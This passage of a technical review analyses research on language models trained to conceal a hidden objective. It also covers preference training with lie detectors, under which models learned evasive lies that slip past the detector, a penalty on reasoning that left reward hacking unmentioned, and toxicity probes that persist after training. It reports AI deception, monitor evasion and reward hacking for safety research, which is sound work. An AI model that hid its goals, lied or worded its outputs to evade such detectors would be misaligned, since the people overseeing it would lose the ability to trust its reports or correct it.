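Hoffend repeated the comparison on the original Llama, which had not been trained to hide anything. The difference for feature 33404 was about zero in that model, compared with 0.0168 in the final organism, so training had changed how the model responded to these texts. Feature 53054 already showed half of its final difference in the original model, so at least part of that difference must come from the wording of the answers.

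A second control used the data from exploitation training, where the paired answers differ in how many biases they exploit. The concealment features showed no difference on these pairs, so they do not respond to every contrast between preferred and rejected answers. But these answers are about ordinary user requests, so a feature for an assistant talking about itself would not activate on them either. A stricter control would compare the concealing answers with honest answers to the same questions from a model with no hidden objective.

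The third control included the whole conversation, and the difference disappeared. Hoffend concludes that the signal is confined to the answer. A simpler explanation is that averaging diluted the difference, because both conversations in a pair are identical up to the last answer. If that answer makes up 200 of 1,000 tokens, the difference between the averaged activations shrinks to roughly a fifth. The published code also cuts each text at 512 tokens. If Hoffend kept that limit for the full conversations, some of the final answers may have been cut off entirely. Running the model on the whole conversation but averaging only over the answer would avoid both problems.

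### How the features changed between stages

In a second analysis, Hoffend repeated the measurement after each stage of training. The table also includes the original Llama's values from the first analysis. Positive numbers mean more activity on concealing answers.

| Feature | Original Llama | After document training | After exploitation training | After interrogation training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
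| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054, "Appreciative Deflection" | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, "Generic AI Self-Description" | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Suppose a developer builds a detector after document training. Feature 33404 looks like the best of the four, so the developer sets a threshold halfway between its averages for concealing and confessing answers. After exploitation training, the difference between those averages is an eleventh as large. Both may then fall on the same side of the threshold, and the detector would flag most answers of both kinds or hardly any. The developer would also have had no reason to include features 53054 and 6725, which separated the answers only after interrogation training.

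Feature 57634 could cause a worse error. After exploitation training, it was more active on confessions, so a detector fitted then would treat high activity as a sign of honesty. One stage later, the relationship had reversed. However, this feature did not pass the strict threshold in the final model, so its reversal is weaker evidence than the changes in the other three features.

Hoffend interprets the sequence as a crude signal to hide something, which exploitation training suppressed and interrogation training replaced with learned deflection. The values for the original Llama don't fully fit this account, because feature 53054 already separated the answers before any of the special training. It later stopped doing so, then separated them twice as strongly as at first. Interrogation training may have restored and strengthened an existing response to this style of writing.

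Each number is also a difference between two averages, so the drop in feature 33404 could mean that it became less active on concealing answers or more active on confessions. Training on the synthetic documents could easily have changed how the model processed the confessions, because both discuss reward models and their biases.

### Why reading a denial is different from making one

At every stage, the model processed the same stored answers without the questions that prompted them. The table therefore shows how each version responds to text in which an assistant conceals something, not what happens inside a version that is concealing something itself.

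The origin of the answers makes this gap larger. Judging by their name and description, Hoffend's pairs are the ones Sheshadri and colleagues used for interrogation training. The model wrote the concealing answers when instructed to lie, and the final version then learned to prefer them to the confessions. The final version's larger differences may partly reflect training on these texts. Testing this would require having each version answer new questions, recording its activations as it writes, and sorting the answers by whether they conceal the objective.

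The SAE stayed frozen at every stage, so a smaller difference may also come from drift rather than a weaker signal. A probe refitted at each stage could help distinguish them, but it would need pairs of answers on the same subjects, because any probe could separate the current pairs by whether they mention reward models.

Averaging the activations before encoding them hides brief signals. Suppose a feature's value before the ReLU is 4 on one token and −1 on nine others. Encoding the tokens separately gives strengths of 4 and nine zeros, an average of 0.4. Averaging first gives

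$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{4 - 9}{10}\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$$

and the feature appears inactive. The method therefore favours features that respond to the tone of a whole answer over those that respond at the moment of a false statement. That may be one reason why the features Hoffend named describe a style.

The statistical test matters less for the conclusions. Hoffend's description of the first analysis mentions paired tests, but the code treats the two groups of answers as unrelated. If both groups vary equally and the two answers in a pair have correlation $\rho$, then

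$$t_{\text{paired}} = \frac{t_{\text{unpaired}}}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

If answers to the same question are positively correlated, which is plausible, the paired result would be stronger. The number of significant features would probably change, but the average differences in the table would not.

Hoffend acknowledges the unpaired tests, the averaging and the lack of causal evidence, and published the code, which lets readers find the other problems. But the work is one person's forum post about one layer of one model organism. It supports the modest claim that features which separate two kinds of text at one stage of training may fail to do so at the next, but it is not good evidence about the features of a model that is actively hiding something.

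Hoffend also tested whether the organism adapts its answers more for reward models than for other readers. Across 2,250 answers, it appeared to follow the stated preferences of reward models and peer reviewers 80.0% of the time and those of general readers 78.4% of the time. These results don't support much of a conclusion, because the scoring was crude (an answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, for instance) and there was no comparison group without a stated preference. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test with articles that revealed someone's preference, and found that the Llama organism responded only slightly more when the preference was a reward model's.

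### Later studies of the organism and its successors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a successor suite, gives clearer evidence that features can help an auditor after a model has learned not to confess. Its researchers trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, also from Llama 3.3 70B, and gave an investigating agent different sets of tools. SAEs helped less than several other tools, but they were decisive for a model that subtly argued against AI regulation. In one training configuration, the agent never detected this behaviour through ordinary conversation, but the most active features on 50 generic prompts had labels such as "AI governance and oversight". As in the original audit, the useful labels named the subject of the hidden behaviour.

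Models were much easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents than from example conversations. The Llama organism's training also began with synthetic documents, so its hidden objective may be unusually easy to find.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 small organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) using the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words. The logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more often in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore fail on an organism because training damaged the model, even if it would work on an undamaged one.

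Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, returned to the Llama organism without using feature labels. They trained a small set of additional weights on other models with known behaviours, so that those models would describe what they had learned, and then attached the weights to the organism. Over 100 general questions, its answers described 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the additional weights. Interrogation training had therefore left at least some of the information recoverable. The answers never stated that the organism was trying to maximize reward-model scores. The method may miss such goals, or the organism may have no such belief to report. The second possibility is consistent with *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which found limited evidence of hidden beliefs in organisms of this kind.

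## Preference training with a lie detector in the labelling step

Sheshadri and colleagues taught the Llama organism to deny its objective without using any activation monitor. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a monitor during training. They let a lie detector influence which answers a model learned to prefer, then checked whether the model became honest or learned to tell lies the detector missed. They saw both outcomes, depending mainly on how many lies the detector caught, which training algorithm they used, and how far they let the model move from an honest starting point.

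### Why a developer would train this way

In preference training, labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to give the kind of answer they choose. If labellers choose a pleasing answer without noticing that it is false, the model learns to lie. Cundy and Gleave assume that low-cost labellers usually choose the lie, while high-cost labellers can recognise it and usually choose the truth. A developer who can't afford high-cost labels for everything could use a lie detector to select which answers the high-cost labellers review.

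Using a lie detector to choose which answers to review can save a lot of money when lies are rare. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, a developer has 120,000 answers, 10% of which are lies, and a budget of 18,000 high-cost labels. Checking answers at random would find 15% of the lies. Spending 3,000 labels on collecting examples for a cheap detector and 15,000 on reviewing the answers it flags would find 80%. They expect developers to adopt similar schemes because of this saving, even though a lie that the detector misses still receives the highest reward.

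### The dataset and the detector

The experiments use DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example has a system prompt with several facts, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the model runs an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that app usage has grown by 12%.

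Cundy and Gleave call an answer deceptive if the earlier context directly contradicts it. This definition makes lies easy to check. But it doesn't fit the whole dataset, because the instructions for writing the examples also asked for lies of omission, which can leave out a fact without contradicting it.

The detector is a logistic regression probe on the middle-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, kept another 5% for the final evaluation, and used the remaining 90% for preference training. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the preference-training examples.

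A developer still has to choose a threshold. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the probe caught roughly 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful answers. False alarms lead to unnecessary and expensive reviews, so a developer has a financial reason to accept a lower detection rate.

### The labelling rule

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a fixed rule. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, turns these rewards into the probability that the labeller chooses the lie:

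$$P(\text{lie chosen}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_{\text{truth}} - R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

For an undetected lie the result is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1-2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

and for a detected lie it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1-(-1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.12.$$

The paper's figure of 73% for the undetected lie matches the formula, but its 5% for the detected lie does not. The paper may have mistakenly used the reward gap between a detected and an undetected lie, which is 3 and would give 4.7%. The error doesn't affect the direction of the incentives, since labellers strongly prefer the truth to a detected lie with either figure.

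The rewards also show when lying pays. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average reward for a lie is

$$-1 \times t + 2 \times (1 - t) = 2 - 3t$$

which is higher than the reward of 1 for the truth only if $t$ is below one third. Cundy and Gleave's standard detector caught at least half of the lies at every threshold they could set. A model that couldn't predict which lies would escape would therefore have done better by telling the truth. If a model learns to lie anyway, it has probably found a kind of lie that the detector tends to miss.

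### On-policy and off-policy training

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama on the answers that the simulated labellers had chosen. This gave them the reference model, and they continued training from it with one of two algorithms.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used DPO, which is off-policy. The model learns from answers it didn't write, in this case one fixed pair for each prompt.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is on-policy, so the model learns from its own attempts. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model, trained on the labelled pairs, scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose five of the answers are truthful and score 1, two are plain lies and score −1, and one is a vaguely worded lie that scores 2. The average is 0.625, so the vague lie is 1.375 above it and each truthful answer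 is 0.375 above it. Training therefore reinforces the vague lie most strongly. DPO can reward this lie only if it is already in the dataset.

In both cases, Cundy and Gleave used the detector only for labelling. GRPO trains the model against a reward model that has learned from the labels roughly which lies the detector misses.

GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the training objective is

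$$J(y, x) = R(y, x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y|x)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the reference. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the model's own answers, so it grows as the model favours answers that the reference would rarely give. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. Suppose a model comes to prefer an evasive lie that it now gives 1,000 times as often as the reference did. That answer contributes $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Cundy and Gleave used by default, the cost is 0.69, less than the 1 point that an undetected lie gains over the truth. At $\beta = 0.2$ the cost is 1.38 and the lie no longer pays.

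### When training produced honesty and when it produced evasion

GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 91% of the time. Cundy and Gleave describe three of the trained models in detail, each on the same 100 prompts:

| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
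|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of answers containing lies rose abruptly to more than 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. Most of these lies got past the detector used in training. The threshold is nearer 60% in an appendix, so its exact value is uncertain. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that it would probably differ on another dataset.

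One reason for the switch is the number of undetected lies the reward model can learn from. With 58,500 labelled pairs, a detector that catches 70% of the lies leaves about 17,500 undetected, while one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of the labellers' choices. It recognised about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70%, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Over the same range, the share of lies in the trained model's answers fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's errors alone can explain such a large drop.

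The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, also mattered. When the detector caught about 68% of the lies, raising $\beta$ reduced lying towards zero. With $\beta$ below 0.05, around 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. At the lowest setting, 0.001, every answer followed the same template, in which the model said it was responding with caution and then cited what "initial reports" suggested. When the detector caught about 91% of the lies, $\beta$ made much less difference.

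DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. For comparison, a model that lied exactly as often as the labellers chose the lie would have a rate of

$$0.73\,(1 - t) + 0.12\,t$$

which is about 23% when the detector catches 82% of the lies, or 17% with the paper's figure of 5% in place of 12%. The DPO model trained at this detection rate lied 15% of the time. It seems to have learned how often labellers prefer a lie without learning which lies escape.

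These rates are less impressive given that the original Llama lied in 22% of its answers before any of this training. Cundy and Gleave checked some of the lies by hand and confirmed they were real, often in scenarios where outsiders are forcing the assistant to lie. A DPO model with a rate just under 25% is therefore no more honest than the original, although the models at 8% and 15% are more honest.

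A high detection rate can also fail to protect against lying if it comes with many false positives. Cundy and Gleave tested a version of the scheme that needs less human review, in which every flagged answer automatically received a reward of −1. With 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, a detector that catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the truthful answers would save 48,600 reviews. Results were similar to those of the main scheme until the detector caught more than 90% of the lies, when lying increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the wrongly flagged truthful answers helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to. They call these results preliminary, and only one model lied markedly more often.

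### Evasion through wording

The detector always read the activations of the original Llama, not those of the model in training. The same text therefore gets the same score however much training changes the model's internals, so the model can lower the score only by writing a different text.

The activation the detector uses for a given text stays the same throughout training, and the model learns to write lies whose activations were already on the safe side of the threshold. In drift, the detector runs on the model being trained, so the activation for the same text can change.

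In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, an AI system running a virtual museum has invented an exhibit about the environmental achievements of a company called PioneerTech. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified these achievements. The detector gave the dataset's answer, a plain "yes", a probability of more than 0.999 of being a lie, and did the same for versions in casual English, Russian and verse. When Cundy and Gleave edited the lie slightly to make it true, the probability fell to almost zero. At least in this example, the detector responds to more than surface style. But they also wrote a false answer by hand that scored only 0.07, using words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately".

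The GRPO model gave similar answers. One described the company's goals as part of its "verified corporate strategies" and added that the claim required no independent verification. It scored 0.0006, while a more direct lie scored 0.119. Another answer scored almost zero but stated that no third party had checked the claims. Cundy and Gleave classify it as a partial truth because it still presents the invented goals as real. If many of the undetected lies were like this one, the model had become somewhat more truthful as well as more evasive, and the headline lying rate would overstate how often the detector missed plain falsehoods.

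In the model that lied 93% of the time, almost all answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Training reduced the scores enough to pass, but often not much further, as one would expect when the reward depends on whether an answer scores above or below the threshold.

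The experiment shows that a detector can become misleading even when neither its direction nor the model it reads has changed. The detector in that run had missed 43% of the lies in the dataset, but it missed nearly all of the lies that the trained model told, because training had selected for lies that the detector classified as "not deceptive". Labels for the insensitive features that Tian and colleagues found could become misleading in the same way. If a label misses a small, recognisable group of texts, a model rewarded for avoiding the label may learn to write mostly texts of that group, even without intending to deceive anyone about its activations.

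The study doesn't show that training taught the model to represent lying differently. Like Hoffend's analysis of stored answers, the detector measured how a model processes a lie it reads rather than one it tells. An appendix plots the same probe's scores on the trained models' own activations, but the probe wasn't refitted, so a low score could mean that the concept had moved, that it had weakened, or that the wording had the same effect as in the original Llama. The internals may well have changed too, since work cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes can fail after reinforcement learning that never targeted them.

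### A detector built from labelled features

Cundy and Gleave also built a lie detector from SAE features. They took public SAEs whose features were already labelled, and selected 1,598 features whose labels matched a list of keywords about deception and honesty. They then trained a logistic regression on the highest, lowest and average strength of each feature over the answer.

The SAE detector had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the probe on raw activations, when both were trained on 3,250 labelled examples. It was also clearly worse with only 300 examples, even though preselected features might be expected to help most when examples are scarce.

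Cundy and Gleave don't test why. One plausible cause is that they chose the features by label. Their keywords include forms of "fraud", "perjury" and "witness", which would select features for deception as a topic. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that such features can stay inactive while a model lies about something else. Other keywords are broader, such as "evidence", "valid" and "probable". Several are word stems, so a search for "fib" might also have returned features about fiber. The regression can give irrelevant features little weight, but it can't use an informative feature that the search left out.

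The SAE's approximate reconstruction may also have lost information that the probe could use. In addition, the probe used only the last token of the answer, while the SAE detector combined values from the whole answer. Running the regression on all SAE features would show how much choosing features by label hurt detection, and running the probe on the SAE's reconstruction would show how much useful information the reconstruction lost.

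An AUROC of 0.903 is still far better than guessing, so deception-labelled features can carry information about lies when a regression combines them. This doesn't confirm the individual labels, because the regression learned each feature's weight from examples of lies. It could have used a feature labelled "honesty" as a sign of lying if that improved the result. A set of 1,598 randomly chosen features might have done nearly as well, but Cundy and Gleave don't report that baseline.

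The comparison measures only detection, but the weaker detector would probably also be riskier in the labelling step. At the same false-positive rate it catches fewer lies, so the reward model would train on more undetected lies. Developers who prefer labelled features because people can read them would have to accept this added risk.

### Recommendations for training with a detector

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of text, training with an off-policy algorithm, and regularizing strongly towards a trusted, honest model. They also recommend held-out monitoring to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

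Several of these would be hard to follow in the training of a frontier model. On-policy algorithms generally give better results than off-policy ones, and developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Detectors may catch more lies in larger models, since the probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But a larger reward model may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave ran the full training only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size.

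The 90% figure also applies to a favourable case, in which the detector is trained on lies from the same dataset as the lies it has to catch. A developer whose model rarely lies may have to train the detector on invented examples, and it could catch a much higher share of those than of the model's own lies. The simulated labellers are also simplified, since they consider only whether an answer is truthful or deceptive, whereas real labellers also care whether it is useful.

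Held-out monitoring matters most for labels because it is the only one of the four measures that could reveal evasion after it has happened. Cundy and Gleave didn't test it with an independent detector. They applied one fixed threshold to all their models and found that it caught more of the lies from models trained with weaker detectors, but they used the same kind of probe on the same activations. A second probe trained on similar examples might miss the same evasive wording. A held-out probe on the trained model's own activations, as in Wehner and Fritz's work on toxicity, would test something different, and so would a person comparing the answers with the facts in the prompt.

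### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A similar effect has appeared in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

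A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to reward hacking appeared in the reasoning. Meanwhile, signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the reasoning, the frequency of these terms stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

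The drop in the use of these terms exaggerates how much hacking went unmentioned. Suppose the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. At the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention 46. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, but mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth. The model may have continued to mention most of its hacks in fewer or milder words.

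As in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the change is in what the model wrote, and Google's figures don't include its activations. A monitor that counted hacking terms would have shown a large improvement while the hacking increased. A probe for reward hacking that wasn't used in training could have tested whether the model still represented shortcuts as shortcuts after it stopped mentioning them.

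## Toxicity probes tested again after the model was trained on them

Cundy and Gleave always ran their lie detector on the original Llama, so their main results can't show whether training changed how the model represents a lie. Wehner and Fritz used toxicity probes to train Gemma-3-1B and found that toxicity was still readable from the activations of most of their trained models. It was least readable in a model they had trained with a text classifier and no probe.

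### What the three measurements distinguish

Wehner and Fritz tested up to three kinds of probe on each trained model. The training probe is the one that supplied the training signal. Held-out probes detect the same concept and also come from the original model's activations, but they played no part in the training. Refitted probes are new ones, trained on the changed model's activations after training has ended. The combination of scores helps to show what happened to the concept:

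| Training probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model encodes the concept much as before |
| Low | High | High | The model has moved away from the one direction used in training |
| Low | Low | High | The encoding has changed more widely, but a linear probe can still read it |
| Low | Low | Low | The concept has weakened or is no longer linear, or the new probes had too few examples |

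None of these patterns shows whether the model has stopped being toxic.

Held-out probes are informative only if they differ from the probe used in training. Wehner and Fritz trained each probe on a different set of 500 responses, and the directions of ten probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. An activation in this model has more than 1,000 entries, so many directions can separate 500 toxic and non-toxic examples about equally well. But all the probes use the same layer and were trained on labels from the same text classifier, so they may share some errors.

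### Preference training with a probe as judge

The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A judge picked the least toxic response as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz trained the model on these pairs with DPO and compared three judges: a text classifier, one probe, and the average of ten probes. They used a version of Gemma without alignment training because the assistant version rarely writes anything toxic.

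| Judge | Toxic responses after training | Training probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The toxicity rates are the share of responses to 100 new prompts that the text classifier flagged. Before training, the rate was 23%. The other columns are AUROCs.

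Training with each of the three judges made the model less toxic, and the probes used as judges still worked afterwards. Toxicity was hardest to read in the model whose training used no information from inside the model, although one would expect a probe to degrade most when developers train on its scores.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training requires the model to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. If a probe is used to select those responses, training would favor keeping the features that the probe reads. Using a text classifier would not have this effect, because the model has no access to what the classifier's judgments are based on.

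The model has no access to the probe either, which weakens this explanation. The probe scored the original model's responses before training began, and DPO then used only the resulting pairs of texts. The three conditions therefore differ only in which two of the five responses the judge picked. Pairs picked by a probe may differ more in whatever the probe detects, which could help to preserve it, but Wehner and Fritz don't test this.

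### Other explanations for the lower scores

The text classifier supplied the labels for the probes and the toxicity rates, and in one condition it was also the judge. A model trained to satisfy the classifier may learn to write insults that the classifier misses. A probe that correctly detects such an insult would count as wrong, so its AUROC would fall even if the model represented toxicity as before. Human labels for the trained model's responses would show whether this happened.

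In the text-classifier model, the refitted probe also scored lower than the held-out probe (0.770 against 0.866), even though it could in principle have used the same direction and scored at least as well. Toxicity must therefore have been more readable than 0.770 implies. The refitted probes may have had too few toxic examples. If Wehner and Fritz again used 500 responses per probe, about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 of the 500 from the original model.

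The test sets may have been small too. A hundred responses from the text-classifier model would include only 11 toxic ones. For $m$ toxic and $n$ non-toxic responses, a common approximation of the standard error of an AUROC $A$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{mn}}$$

Wehner and Fritz don't report how many responses they used to calculate the AUROCs. If they used 100, the standard error is about 0.09 for the score of 0.770 and about 0.05 for 0.926. The gap between those two refitted scores would then be about 1.6 standard errors, which could well be chance. The gap between the text-classifier model and the ten-probe model would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is less likely to be chance. However, these standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and each row of the table comes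 from a single run. Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy.

There is some independent evidence that ordinary preference training can make a concept harder for probes to detect. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six training methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, then fitted new probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. DPO lowered the probes' accuracy in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 but not in SmolLM3. Two other methods, GRPO and KTO, generally raised it. Sinha and colleagues link the loss under DPO to rotated features, but rotation alone can't explain it, because a newly fitted probe would learn the rotated directions. The probes were fitted to detect AI raters' preferences, a broader concept than toxicity.

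A model may still represent a concept that a probe can no longer read at one layer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic while leaving the weights that promote toxic words almost unchanged. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models and concluded that weaker activity in a few "toxic neurons" is only part of the mechanism. According to Sinha and colleagues, the GPT-2 study also showed that toxicity became less readable in early layers and moved to later ones. Wehner and Fritz fitted their probes only to layer 20, so they could have missed a similar move in Gemma.

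### Training with the probe in the loss

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and penalized it when the probe detected toxicity. A developer might do this to learn from unfiltered social media posts without making a model more toxic. The loss was

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p(h)$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the comments, $p(h)$ is the probe's estimated probability that the averaged activation $h$ is toxic, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe stayed frozen.

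This setup puts much more direct pressure on the activations than the preference experiment did, because the comments are fixed and the model can't lower the penalty by writing something milder. It can only change how it processes the same toxic text so that the probe scores it as less toxic, which is close to a definition of obfuscation.

The effect was nevertheless small. The training probe scored 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without a penalty. The refitted probes scored 0.973. These scores are consistent with the model's activations moving slightly away from one direction while toxicity remains readable along others. But if the test again used 100 responses, the training probe's drop is only about one standard error. With ten probes used in turn, the training probes scored 0.958 and the refitted ones 0.957.

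The penalty also had little effect on behaviour. Fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to as much as 1,000 never brought the rate below 32%. The rate was 35% in one table and 37% in another for what appears to be the same ten-probe setting, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Wehner and Fritz think that the penalty lowered the probe's scores for all responses while mostly preserving their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so it would barely change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would start to miss toxic responses. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) measured a shift of this kind after reinforcement learning. Positive scores from its frozen probe indicated that a problem's answer could be derived. In ten trained models, the average score was +22 to +27 for derivable problems and +2 to +13 for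 underivable ones. The original cutoff therefore misclassified the average underivable problem, even though the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. If AUROC is high after training, a developer can probably still use the old probe but may need to set a new threshold.

Toxicity is also an easy concept to recover. The probes average the activations over the response, and a model that has just written an insult will almost inevitably encode its words, whereas a lie can use the same words as an honest answer. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has since reported a similar result for harmfulness and for dishonesty, a less visible concept, in larger models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Newly trained probes could read both concepts about as well after training as before. As Wehner and Fritz point out about their own preference experiment, the fact that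 probes can still read a concept doesn't show whether a model has stopped reasoning in a toxic way or only stopped writing toxic text.

### A probe as the reward for correcting errors

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The "features" in the title are concepts that probes read from activations, not entries in an SAE dictionary. They trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims and corrections with a web search, and the reward probes learned to predict its verdicts at about a ninetieth of the cost. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors initially. The rest depended on a monitor that found errors and prompted the model to fix them.

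During training, the reward probes read the original model's activations, as Cundy and Gleave's detector did, so the model being trained could not increase its reward by changing its own activations.

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's activations. They had the model write 32 possible corrections for each error and used the probes to select the best one. The share of successful corrections was essentially the same whichever model's activations they ran the probes on. This test used one seed. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, so the probes would have selected the same correction even if training had lowered every score by 0.2.

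Prasad and colleagues used a separate probe to detect the false claims, and never trained the model for or against it. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. On the trained model, with a fixed threshold, 85% to 88% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% to 61% of the hallucinations. These figures don't show whether training made the probe worse, because the two tests used different measures and the later one also depended on another probe to locate the claims.

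The study is good evidence that a probe can supply a useful reward and still rank answers correctly afterwards. It is weaker evidence that a probe would still rank them correctly if the reward came from the activations of the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues also warn that the model might learn to evade the probes with more optimization than the 360 training steps they used.

### Refitting a dictionary of features

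Refitting an SAE is harder than refitting a probe because the new features are unlabelled. Someone has to work out which of them, if any, corresponds to the old feature labelled "toxicity".

Two dictionaries can differ greatly even when the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. The threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

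Some of the features that did not reappear had good labels. One feature's label, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. That feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words.

More training data helps, but only partly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on the activations of 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They applied the same matching rule to two types of SAE: the ReLU type with a sparsity penalty, and BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch. With 50 million tokens, the agreement with the reference was:

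| Model | SAE type | Same partner in both pairings | Shared features |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 82.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 84.7% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 79.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 69.4% | 14.9% |

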